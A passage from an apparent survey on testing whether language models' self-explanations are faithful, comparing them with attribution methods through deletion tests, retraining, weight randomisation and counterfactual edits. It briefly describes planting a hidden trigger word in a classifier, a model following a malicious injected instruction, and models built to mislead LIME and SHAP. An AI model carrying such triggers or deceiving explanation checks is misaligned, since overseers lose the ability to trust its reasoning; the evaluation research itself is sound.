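where m is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the correct order is "superb", "delightful", "film", "slow". Swapping "delightful" and "film" gives a correlation of 0.8, and the top two words no longer decide the answer. Swapping "film" and "slow" also gives 0.8, but the top two words stay the same. When a self-explanation names only a few words, it is more informative to count how many of them are among the attribution's highest-ranked words.

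### Scoring an edited input

Validity is the share of edited inputs that get the intended answer:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

Here N is the number of inputs, y′ is the intended answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Kalyvas and colleagues instead use the flip rate, which counts any change of answer. Validity and flip rate are the same when there are only two possible answers, but otherwise they can differ. In one example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, a Llama model answered 16 to a maths problem and then had to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. It changed one number, then answered 26 to the revised problem. This counts towards the flip rate but not towards validity.

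The usual measure of minimality is

normalised edit distance = number of insertions, deletions and replacements / max(|x|, |x′|)

where |x| is the length of the input. Shortening the four-word review to "slow film" has a distance of 0.50 in words but 0.67 in characters, so researchers need to state the unit. Some report closeness, which is 1 minus this distance.

Validity means little without the edit distance, because a model could reach 100% by replacing every positive review with "A terrible film". Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured a validity of 99% for Gemma 2 27B and 98% for Mistral Small 24B on single sentences from film reviews. But the average distance of the valid edits was 72% for Gemma and 48% for Mistral.

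The average distance can also mislead if it covers only valid edits. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the larger Llama model had an average distance of 5%, but only 13% of its edits were valid. A method that succeeds only on easy inputs can seem to need very small edits. It is better to compare edit sizes on the inputs where every method succeeded, as Ramon and colleagues did for deletions.

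The edited input also has to go to the model in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls this essential, since the original prediction could otherwise bias the result. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested the edits both ways, and the difference was sometimes enormous:

| Model and task | Validity in a new conversation | Validity with the earlier conversation in view |
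|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths problems | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hypothetical decisions about people | 33% | 9% |

On the maths problems, the earlier conversation includes the target number, so the model may repeat it. In the last two rows, the model may be repeating its original answer. Either way, the test no longer measures how the model responds to the edited input alone.

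This restriction applies only to the test. The original answer can stay in context while the model writes the edit, and Kalyvas and colleagues found that keeping it there gave the highest flip rate in 12 of their 20 settings.

### Equal numbers of words and equal edits

The next table shows which measures apply to each form of explanation.

| Measure | Applies directly to | How to apply it to the other form |
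|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | A list of words | List the original words that the edit changed |
| Area under the deletion curve, Spearman's correlation | A full ranking | One edit doesn't provide a ranking |
| Validity, edit distance | An edited input | Delete or replace the listed words |

The simplest way to compare the two lists is to cut the attribution's list to the length of the self-explanation. If the model names three words for one review and seven for another, the researcher takes the attribution's top three words for the first and top seven for the second. DeYoung and colleagues use one length per dataset, the average length of the evidence that people marked. That works for comparing attributions with each other, but a self-explanation may be longer or shorter than that average.

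For edited inputs, the researcher can count the words that the model changed, have an editor replace the same number of top-ranked words, and test both texts. Alternatively, the researcher can let every method change 5%, 10% and 20% of the words and report validity at each level. A method then can't raise its validity just by making larger edits.

Converting an edit into a list of words loses information. Kalyvas and colleagues align the two texts to find the insertions, deletions and replacements. One can then list the deleted and replaced words, remove them from the original and compute comprehensiveness. But changing "superb" to "hardly superb" reverses the meaning without changing any original word, so the list would be empty. If the edit replaces "film" with "disaster", the list contains "film", although the answer changed because of "disaster".

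Kalyvas and colleagues use the alignment to compute the share of edits that fall on evidence people marked. This share measures plausibility, which their results show can diverge from faithfulness. When they had models identify the key evidence before editing it, the share rose and the flip rate fell.

### Methods that suit the test

As in the tests of MExGen, attribution methods that work by deleting words have an advantage in deletion tests. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion gets the best possible score on two such tests. One measures how often deleting the top word changes the answer, and the other correlates the attribution with the effect of deleting each word alone. Occlusion's values are exactly those effects, so no other method can score higher. Occlusion gives the four-word review the values 0, 0, −1, 0, which score perfectly on the second test but don't distinguish "superb" from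 "film".

Zhou and Shah then ask why people who trust a measure don't search directly for the explanation that maximises it. They do this for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, building a ranking word by word and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The table gives results for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on sentences averaging 19 words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
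|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random values | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

LIME and SHAP, which run the model on texts with many words removed, come closest to the direct search. Part of their advantage is fair, since predicting the effect of deletions is a legitimate aim. Researchers can make the test fairer to self-explanations by asking the model which words' deletion would lower its confidence most. They can also use one kind of removal to compute the attribution and another to test it.

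The first and last rows can serve as the ends of a scale. LIME's difference is 90% of the way from random values to the direct search, and the gradient norm's is 30%. Scores in this form would be easier to compare across models, because models vary in how much their outputs change when words are missing.

Zhou and Shah recommend the direct search as an explanation method because it also did well on other measures and on tests with known answers. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raises comprehensiveness without changing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. On questions about medical trials, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. A high score of this kind may therefore reflect how the model handles text with words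 removed more than how it handles the text being explained.

### Retraining on damaged inputs

Texts with missing words look unnatural to a model, as Hase and colleagues argued, so a fall in confidence may be partly a reaction to the damage. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two causes. It has four steps:

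1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

The new models have been trained on images with grey patches, so the patches themselves should no longer confuse them. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information.

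They also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it fell only after they had removed all 12 useless features. On real photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly did better than random, and both combine many noisy gradients by squaring them or taking their variance.

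Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five runs each, requires training 1,350 networks, which would be infeasible with a large language model. The new networks also aren't the one that produced the attributions, and they may learn to use features that the original ignored. Retraining can also miss the importance of redundant features. If "superb" and "delightful" always appeared together, deleting "superb" everywhere would not lower a retrained classifier's accuracy, because "delightful" would carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they remove features at several levels so that a sudden fall in accuracy can reveal a redundant group.

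*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more serious objection, which is that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score. Blurring can't add information about the model, since it uses only the map, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant called ROAD. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing pixels without using any information about the model left a retrained network with 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, and 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

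Something similar could happen with text, although Song and colleagues tested only images. A self-explanation often quotes a whole phrase, and deleting a phrase can remove more of the meaning than deleting the scattered words an attribution may select.

### Random controls

An explanation's score is hard to interpret without a random baseline. On a fact-checking dataset, DeYoung and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.037 for attention weights, 0.059 for gradients and 0.212 for LIME. Random values scored 0.034, so attention weights were hardly better than chance.

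The random words should match the explanation in number. They should also match it in arrangement, because of the effect Song and colleagues found. If a self-explanation quotes a five-word phrase, the control should be a random five-word phrase. For edited inputs, the same editor should replace the same number of randomly chosen words, as Ross and colleagues did in one version of MiCE.

If a model's answers vary between runs, the evaluation also needs a control that resubmits the original input unchanged. If the model answers "positive" to a review 80% of the time and "negative" 20%, two answers to that review will differ 32% of the time. A flip rate of 40% after an edit would then be only 8 percentage points above the control.

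### Using attributions as the yardstick

Some researchers skip these tests and judge a self-explanation by comparing attributions. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compute which input words influenced the model's answer and which influenced the explanation it wrote afterwards. Their measure, CC-SHAP, works as follows:

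1. Estimate a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token's influence on the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For the four-word review, the Shapley values for the answer become 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 and 0. If the explanation depends equally on the two words of praise and on nothing else, CC-SHAP is 0.82. If it depends equally on "superb" and "film", CC-SHAP is 0.41.

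Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and eight existing tests to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. Results varied widely between tests. On one task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. Chat models mostly had higher CC-SHAP scores than their base models, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. The highest score in their main results, 0.35, was for GPT-2 on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

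"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" argues that CC-SHAP and the other tests measure self-consistency, which it treats as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could rely on the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them quite differently. CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation claims. The explanation "The word 'superb' had no influence on my answer" depends heavily on the word "superb", so it could score well even when it is false.

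CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* reduces this time by using LIME and integrated gradients instead. It presents the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a collection of over 85,000 answers by two small Llama models and 428,000 explanations of them, with attributions from both methods. For each answer to a multiple-choice question, the model wrote five explanations. On one dataset, Spearman's correlation between the LIME values for the answer and those for the explanation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Cosine similarity varied only from 0.077 to 0.087, so the researchers prefer Spearman's correlation. But random error in LIME would also spread out the scores, so a wide spread alone doesn't show that the measure is better.

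They then trained the 8B model to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest-scoring one. The average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy barely changed. Training only on the highest-scoring explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11. The gains carried over to other datasets, which suggests that the training signal wasn't pure noise, but they mostly disappeared under a different attribution method. Cosine similarity also improved, which they take as evidence that the model hadn't merely exploited quirks of LIME. I find this unconvincing because cosine similarity and correlation were computed from the same LIME values.

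The researchers also report that LIME and integrated gradients chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time and that their top three overlapped by about 60%, which they describe as moderate agreement. But two unrelated rankings of five explanations would share a first choice 20% of the time, and their top threes would overlap by 60% on average. If the reported 60% is also an average, the two established methods apparently agreed no more than chance would predict, even though they were applied to the same model.

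The same risk affects simpler designs that compare an attribution with the words a model names. Suppose the four-word classifier correctly named "superb" and "delightful". That answer, written as 1, 1, 0, 0, would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the Shapley values and 0 with the occlusion values. Before using an attribution to judge a self-explanation, researchers should at least show that the attribution beats random words in a deletion test on the same model, and then repeat the comparison with a second attribution method.

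## Checking the attribution method itself

An attribution that beats random words in a deletion test contains some information about the model, but the method or its software may still be faulty. A self-explanation that outscores a faulty baseline may also be poor. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use explanation methods. 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. The checks below start with the easiest, and only the last needs a model whose correct explanation is known.

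### Randomising the weights

An attribution should describe one particular trained model, so it should change when the model loses its training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute attributions for some inputs on the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the attributions again.
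3. Continue down through the layers until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the attributions are to the original ones.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

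A method fails if its attributions stay the same when the model changes. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would fail because it doesn't use the model at all, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. For text, a dictionary of emotional words would fail for the same reason. It would mark "superb", "delightful" and "slow" in the four-word review however the classifier used them, and the result would look plausible.

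Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of image classifiers and checked whether the attributions changed, as they should. They did for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Attributions from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every layer was random. The combination of guided backpropagation and GradCAM also failed this test.

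For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the similarity measure. Spearman's correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the correlation between absolute values stayed high, as did two measures of the maps' visual similarity, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, so with a black reference input, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are.

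### Two objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail the check because of the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network's map may highlight it too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of untrained networks.

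This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model in some cases, but not that its maps are informative on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, and their network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have relied on the correct half. For text, their objection means that test inputs should contain several words that could plausibly matter, because almost any method will pick out "superb" if it is the only opinion word in a review.

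In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why two tests of attribution methods gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test, but they beat gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked parts of an image and measured the effect on the model. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP and so had an interest in defending it, but their two explanations hold regardless.

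One explanation is that noisy maps pass the test easily. SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original test, depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so they score close to the best possible on the test even though they contain no information. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why they passed.

Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of internal units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 6%. A faithful attribution should therefore keep some of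 its structure after the top layers are randomised.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an attribution at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods by how much their attributions change. A larger change doesn't necessarily mean a better baseline, but any baseline that fails the test needs investigation.

### Randomising a transformer

Binder and colleagues tested only image networks, but part of their argument applies directly to LLMs. Some of their networks had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so randomising one block may not change the answer much. In that case, a faithful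 attribution wouldn't change much either. Researchers should therefore record how much both the model's scores and the attribution change. The attribution method fails the test if the attribution stays the same when the scores have changed completely.

The best evidence on text comes from Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They randomised the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier from the top layer down and compared integrated gradients before and after. The median cosine similarity was close to zero, with or without multiplying by the input. The multiplication had preserved the outline of images, but for text the terms can cancel when summed over each token's embedding coordinates, leaving little trace of the input.

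This is encouraging for integrated gradients, but the experiment used only about ten inputs. The median can also hide a problem. If a random output layer reverses the sign of every value in half the runs and changes nothing in the rest, the correlations are 1 and −1 and their median is zero, even though the method ranks the words by size in the same order every time. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. Sign reversals could explain this, but so could short sentences, since two random rankings of seven tokens often have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4. Also reporting the correlation of absolute values for each run would help to distinguish between these explanations.

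For images, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own transformer and also found low similarity after randomisation. Neither study provides much evidence about LLMs with billions of parameters, so anyone using a gradient method as a baseline for such a model should run the test on that model.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values use only the model's outputs, so a simpler version of the test is enough. The researcher replaces the model's scores with random numbers and runs the method again. If "superb" still ranks first in run after run, the software is probably reusing old scores or ranking the words by something other than the scores. This test also works for a model behind an API.

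### Shifting the embeddings

Kindermans and colleagues introduced the next check in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. It adds the same constant to every input and has the model subtract that constant before doing anything else. Every output stays the same, so an attribution that changes must depend on something other than the model's behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people can manipulate saliency maps.

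Take the token from the section on gradients, with the embedding (2, −1) and the derivatives 0.3 and 0.9. Now add 1 to each coordinate of every embedding, and subtract it again inside the model:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Derivatives | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The gradient passes. Input times gradient changes sign, so a token that seemed to count against the answer now seems to support it.

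Integrated gradients attributions also change after the shift if the reference input is a vector of zeros, because zero then corresponds to a different point in the model's original space. If the reference is the embedding of a real token, such as a mask token, it shifts with the input and the attributions stay the same. Methods that delete words from the text always pass this test because the shift doesn't change the model's scores.

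Failing this check doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong. If Sundararajan and colleagues are right that training gives unimportant words short vectors, then zero has a meaning in the original model that the shift removes. But a researcher whose results depend on a zero reference should be able to defend that choice or show that the comparison with self-explanation comes out the same with another reference.

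### Repeating the run with other seeds

LIME and Kernel SHAP draw their perturbed inputs at random, so two runs on the same review can give different rankings. Explaining a few inputs several times with different random seeds shows how much the rankings vary. If the top words change from run to run, the method needs more samples.

The number of samples needed depends on how close the words are and how badly the linear model fits. For the four-word classifier, the equally weighted LIME fit is wrong by 0.5 on every input. With N random subsets, this gives each coefficient a standard error of about 1/√N, and the difference between two coefficients a standard error of √(2/N). Suppose two words in a longer review have true values that differ by 0.1, and the fit is equally poor. The chance that two runs put them in the same order is then:

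| Perturbed inputs per run | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 86% |
| 1,600 | over 99% |

Halving the gap between the words quadruples the number of samples needed. A narrow kernel also raises it.

Some rankings never become stable because two words have exactly the same true value. "Superb" and "delightful" are tied in this way, so two runs will rank them in the same order only half the time, even with a million samples. This isn't a fault in the method, and it doesn't matter if the researcher deletes both words anyway. It's therefore better to check whether the set of top words and their values are stable than to require the same order.

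In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) added samples until the explanations stopped changing significantly, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. This can be expensive with an API. Ten runs of 1,000 queries on each of 50 reviews would take 500,000 calls, so it makes sense to choose the sample size on a few reviews first.

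Gradients and integrated gradients involve no sampling, so they pass the stability check automatically, as would the dictionary of emotional words. A usable baseline must be stable, but stability is not evidence that the attribution is right.

### When two methods disagree

Once each method gives stable results, the researcher can compare them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about such comparisons. 88% said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 84% had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the attribution values could not be compared between methods.

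From these answers, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. Suppose one method gives "superb", "delightful", "slow" and "film" the values 1.1, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.8, −0.2, −1.0 and 0.1. Ranking the words by absolute value and taking the top three gives:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists include | 1.00 |
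| Sign agreement | The same, but the signs must match | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the positions must match | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but signs and positions must match | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of words in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all words | 0.40 |

The same two attributions can therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. The agreement expected by chance also varies. For one data set with seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

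Their results for text are more informative. They explained a news classifier, an LSTM (a type of network common before transformers), and compared the methods' top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This pattern is expected because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second estimates contributions.

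A disagreement between two attribution methods is an error only if both estimate the same quantity. Two LIME runs with different seeds should match, and so should Kernel SHAP and exact Shapley values if both remove words in the same way. Occlusion and Shapley values estimate different quantities, so they can both be right even when one gives the word "superb" a score of 0 and the other gives it a score of 1.

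When it isn't clear which kind of disagreement has occurred, the researcher can find an input on which the two methods make different predictions and run the model on it. If an occlusion value doesn't match the effect of deleting the word, the software has a bug. If each method correctly predicts what it claims to predict, the researcher has to decide which quantity the self-explanation was supposed to report. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) attributes the wider disagreement to a ground truth, a causal model, that exists but is hard to reach.

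Few people seem to settle disagreements between explanations by testing the model. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods give similar results, but this changes the model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one. Counterfactuals have the same problem. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared 92,000 explanations and found very high disagreement between the methods that generated them. It warns that a malicious user could choose an explanation that includes or leaves out a particular feature. But as with the refused loans, the methods often disagree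 because they choose different true explanations.

### Saying what would count against the baseline

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that such confusion persists because researchers keep inventing methods without defining what the methods should achieve. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining their goal. The model's classifications matched the team's own in 88% of the 25 cases the team checked, so these percentages are approximate.

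Their checklist has five items: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the definition, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The first three apply in full to an attribution that serves only as a baseline, but the last two matter less. "LIME is a faithful baseline" is too vague to test. An experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as "deleting the three words LIME ranks highest lowers the log-odds of the answer more than deleting three random words, in at least 90% of reviews".

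They also point out that randomisation, deletion and retraining test different properties, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Their example of a well-defined goal is the counterfactual explanation, which comes with its own test. Attributions have no built-in test, so the researcher has to choose one, preferably before seeing which method it favours.

### Planting a known answer

The most direct check is to explain a model whose reasons are already known. For a sentiment classifier, the procedure could be:

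1. Choose a word that has nothing to do with sentiment, such as "Tuesday".
2. Train a copy of the model to label every review that contains it negative.
3. Confirm on new reviews that adding the word makes the answer negative and removing it restores the original answer.
4. Compute attributions and count how often "Tuesday" ranks first.
5. Repeat this on the original model, where it should rarely do so.

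The method fails if it often misses the planted word in the trained copy, or if it ranks the word just as highly in the original model. Step 3 is essential because a model may not use a feature that its designer meant it to use. The test reviews should also be ones that the model would classify as positive without the planted word. If a review is already negative, removing "Tuesday" may change nothing, and an occlusion value of zero would be correct.

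Yona and Greenfeld's tasks were tests of this kind for images. Two results from earlier sections are close to such tests for language models. ContextCite nearly always found the malicious instruction that the model had followed, and AttnLRP did far better than the gradient norm on the Llama models in Arras and colleagues' verb test. The verb test is less certain because nobody planted the rule, so a model could sometimes choose the right verb form from another word, and a faithful attribution would then count as wrong.

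The same idea works through an API if the researcher puts the cause in the prompt instead of the weights. For example, the instruction "answer 'negative' if the review mentions a day of the week" is a known cause of the model's answer if removing the instruction changes that answer.

Passing doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a harder case. A planted word is usually one strong cause, but an ordinary review may contain ten weak, overlapping ones, and a method that finds the planted word may divide the credit badly among them. Passing also doesn't protect against deliberate deception. As Krishna and colleagues note, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model so that LIME and SHAP misidentify what it relies on.

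## How attribution methods compare with models' own explanations

Some studies test a model's own explanations only against its behaviour, for example by having the model edit a text and checking whether its answer changes when it is given the edited version. Others also run an attribution method on the same inputs, and only these can show which explanation is better. Studies without an attribution method still show how much self-explanations vary with the model, the task and the prompt.

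### Counterfactuals tested without a baseline

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested three kinds of self-explanation from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The model either edited a text so that its answer would change, listed the words it needed for its answer, or blacked out those words. An edit passed if the answer changed as intended in a new conversation. A list or a blacked-out text passed if the model answered "unknown" once the words were gone. On film reviews, the most faithful kind was the edit for Llama 2, the list for Mistral and the blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits were faithful only on film reviews, and its lists were faithful only on two of the other three tasks. A bad result for one kind of self-explanation is therefore weak evidence about another,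 even from the same model.

The "unknown" test also depends on how readily a model reports that it can't answer. When Randl and colleagues masked every word of their test texts, Llama 3 8B reported that the text was missing for 83% of food-recall notices but only 19% of film reviews. A model that still gives an answer for a fully masked review would fail the test even if its list were perfect.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested edits from seven open models on six datasets. On single sentences from film reviews, six of the seven models produced valid counterfactuals more than 80% of the time. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, validity ranged from 0% to 13%, and only one model reached 10%. In the earlier example where Llama aimed for 25 and then answered 26, the correct answer to its revised problem was 22. Llama made one mistake in writing the problem and another in solving it, so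 the low validity partly reflects poor arithmetic. Deleting the words an attribution ranks highest would also do poorly on this task, since removing a number from a problem is unlikely to make the answer 25.

The paper also states that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones. Its table contradicts this for Llama, whose 70B model beat the 8B model on all six datasets, by 9 to 61 percentage points. The results for Mistral and Gemma are mixed. Across the three families, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. The paper may have swapped "smaller" and "larger" in that statement. It mentions one dataset as an exception where the larger Gemma model does better, but on that dataset the smaller model scored 91% and the larger one 23%.

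Asking the model to name the decisive words first and then change only those had no consistent effect. On hypothetical decisions about people, validity for Llama 70B fell from 90% to 47%. On the maths problems, validity for Mistral Small apparently rose from 0% to 74%, while no other model exceeded 10%. But Mistral Small's validity with the earlier conversation in view fell from 86% to 1%, so the columns for validity with and without the conversation may have been swapped.

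*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* measures how much larger the edits are than they need to be. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read short descriptions of people or houses with two to four features, such as age and education, and made a yes-or-no prediction. Each dataset contained every combination of feature values, at most 1,936, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. In the income data, for example, raising someone's age by 8 years is a distance of about 0.05.

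When models were simply asked for a counterfactual, their edits nearly always changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three datasets, but its edits exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When models were asked for the smallest possible change, their edits were usually too small to change the answer. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

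The models apparently don't predict their own answers while writing these edits. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to work out how it would answer the edited question. Explicit instructions to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

These datasets would suit an attribution baseline because the best possible edit is known. A researcher could rank the features by attribution, change them step by step, and measure how far the result is from the nearest counterfactual. The study compares the models only with the exhaustive search.

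Kalyvas and colleagues studied model size more systematically, with ten Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, two tasks and three prompts. Each doubling in size was associated with an average rise of 11.9 percentage points in the flip rate (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7), but the rise was not steady on both tasks. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate, averaged over the prompts, rose from 4% at 1B to 90% at 8B, then levelled off and was 89% at 70B. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it kept rising, from 63% at 8B to 89% at 70B. The very low rates may also come from models that gave every review the same label, so that no edit could flip their answer, and not only from poor self-explanation.

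None of these four studies includes an attribution baseline in its main results, so a validity of 98% or 6% can't show whether a model explains itself better or worse than LIME-C or MiCE would explain it.

### ChatGPT against LIME and occlusion

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with LIME and occlusion on 100 sentences from film reviews. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT either gave every word and punctuation mark a number from −1 to 1 or listed only the most important words. It gave the explanation before classifying the sentence in half of the conditions and after classifying it in the rest. On comprehensiveness, sufficiency and three other deletion tests, the self-explanations did about as well as LIME and occlusion, but the methods often disagreed about which words mattered.

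Part of the reason may be that the score was the self-reported confidence in ChatGPT's replies, usually a round number such as 0.8 or 1.0. Suppose this confidence is 0.9 for a 20-word sentence and for 17 of the 20 versions with one word removed. Occlusion then gives those 17 words a value of 0, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary. If most deletions leave the confidence unchanged, the methods will also get similar results in a deletion test, however different their rankings are.

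Huang and colleagues conclude that such predictions are too coarse for computing or evaluating explanations properly. They blame the usual tests more than the model, since a person couldn't say how much one word in a long sentence matters either. That is a fair point about people, but it also makes the equal scores weak evidence that the explanations are equally good. The study also used only 100 sentences. With a sample that small, the difference between two flip rates near 50% can have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

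### Small open models against gradients

Randl and colleagues used open models so they could compute gradients. They tested two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B on 200 titles of food-recall notices, which the models sorted by type of hazard, and 200 excerpts from film reviews. Each model explained its output by quoting phrases and by editing the text, as in the earlier film-review example. The researchers turned each edit into a word list by marking the original tokens it changed.

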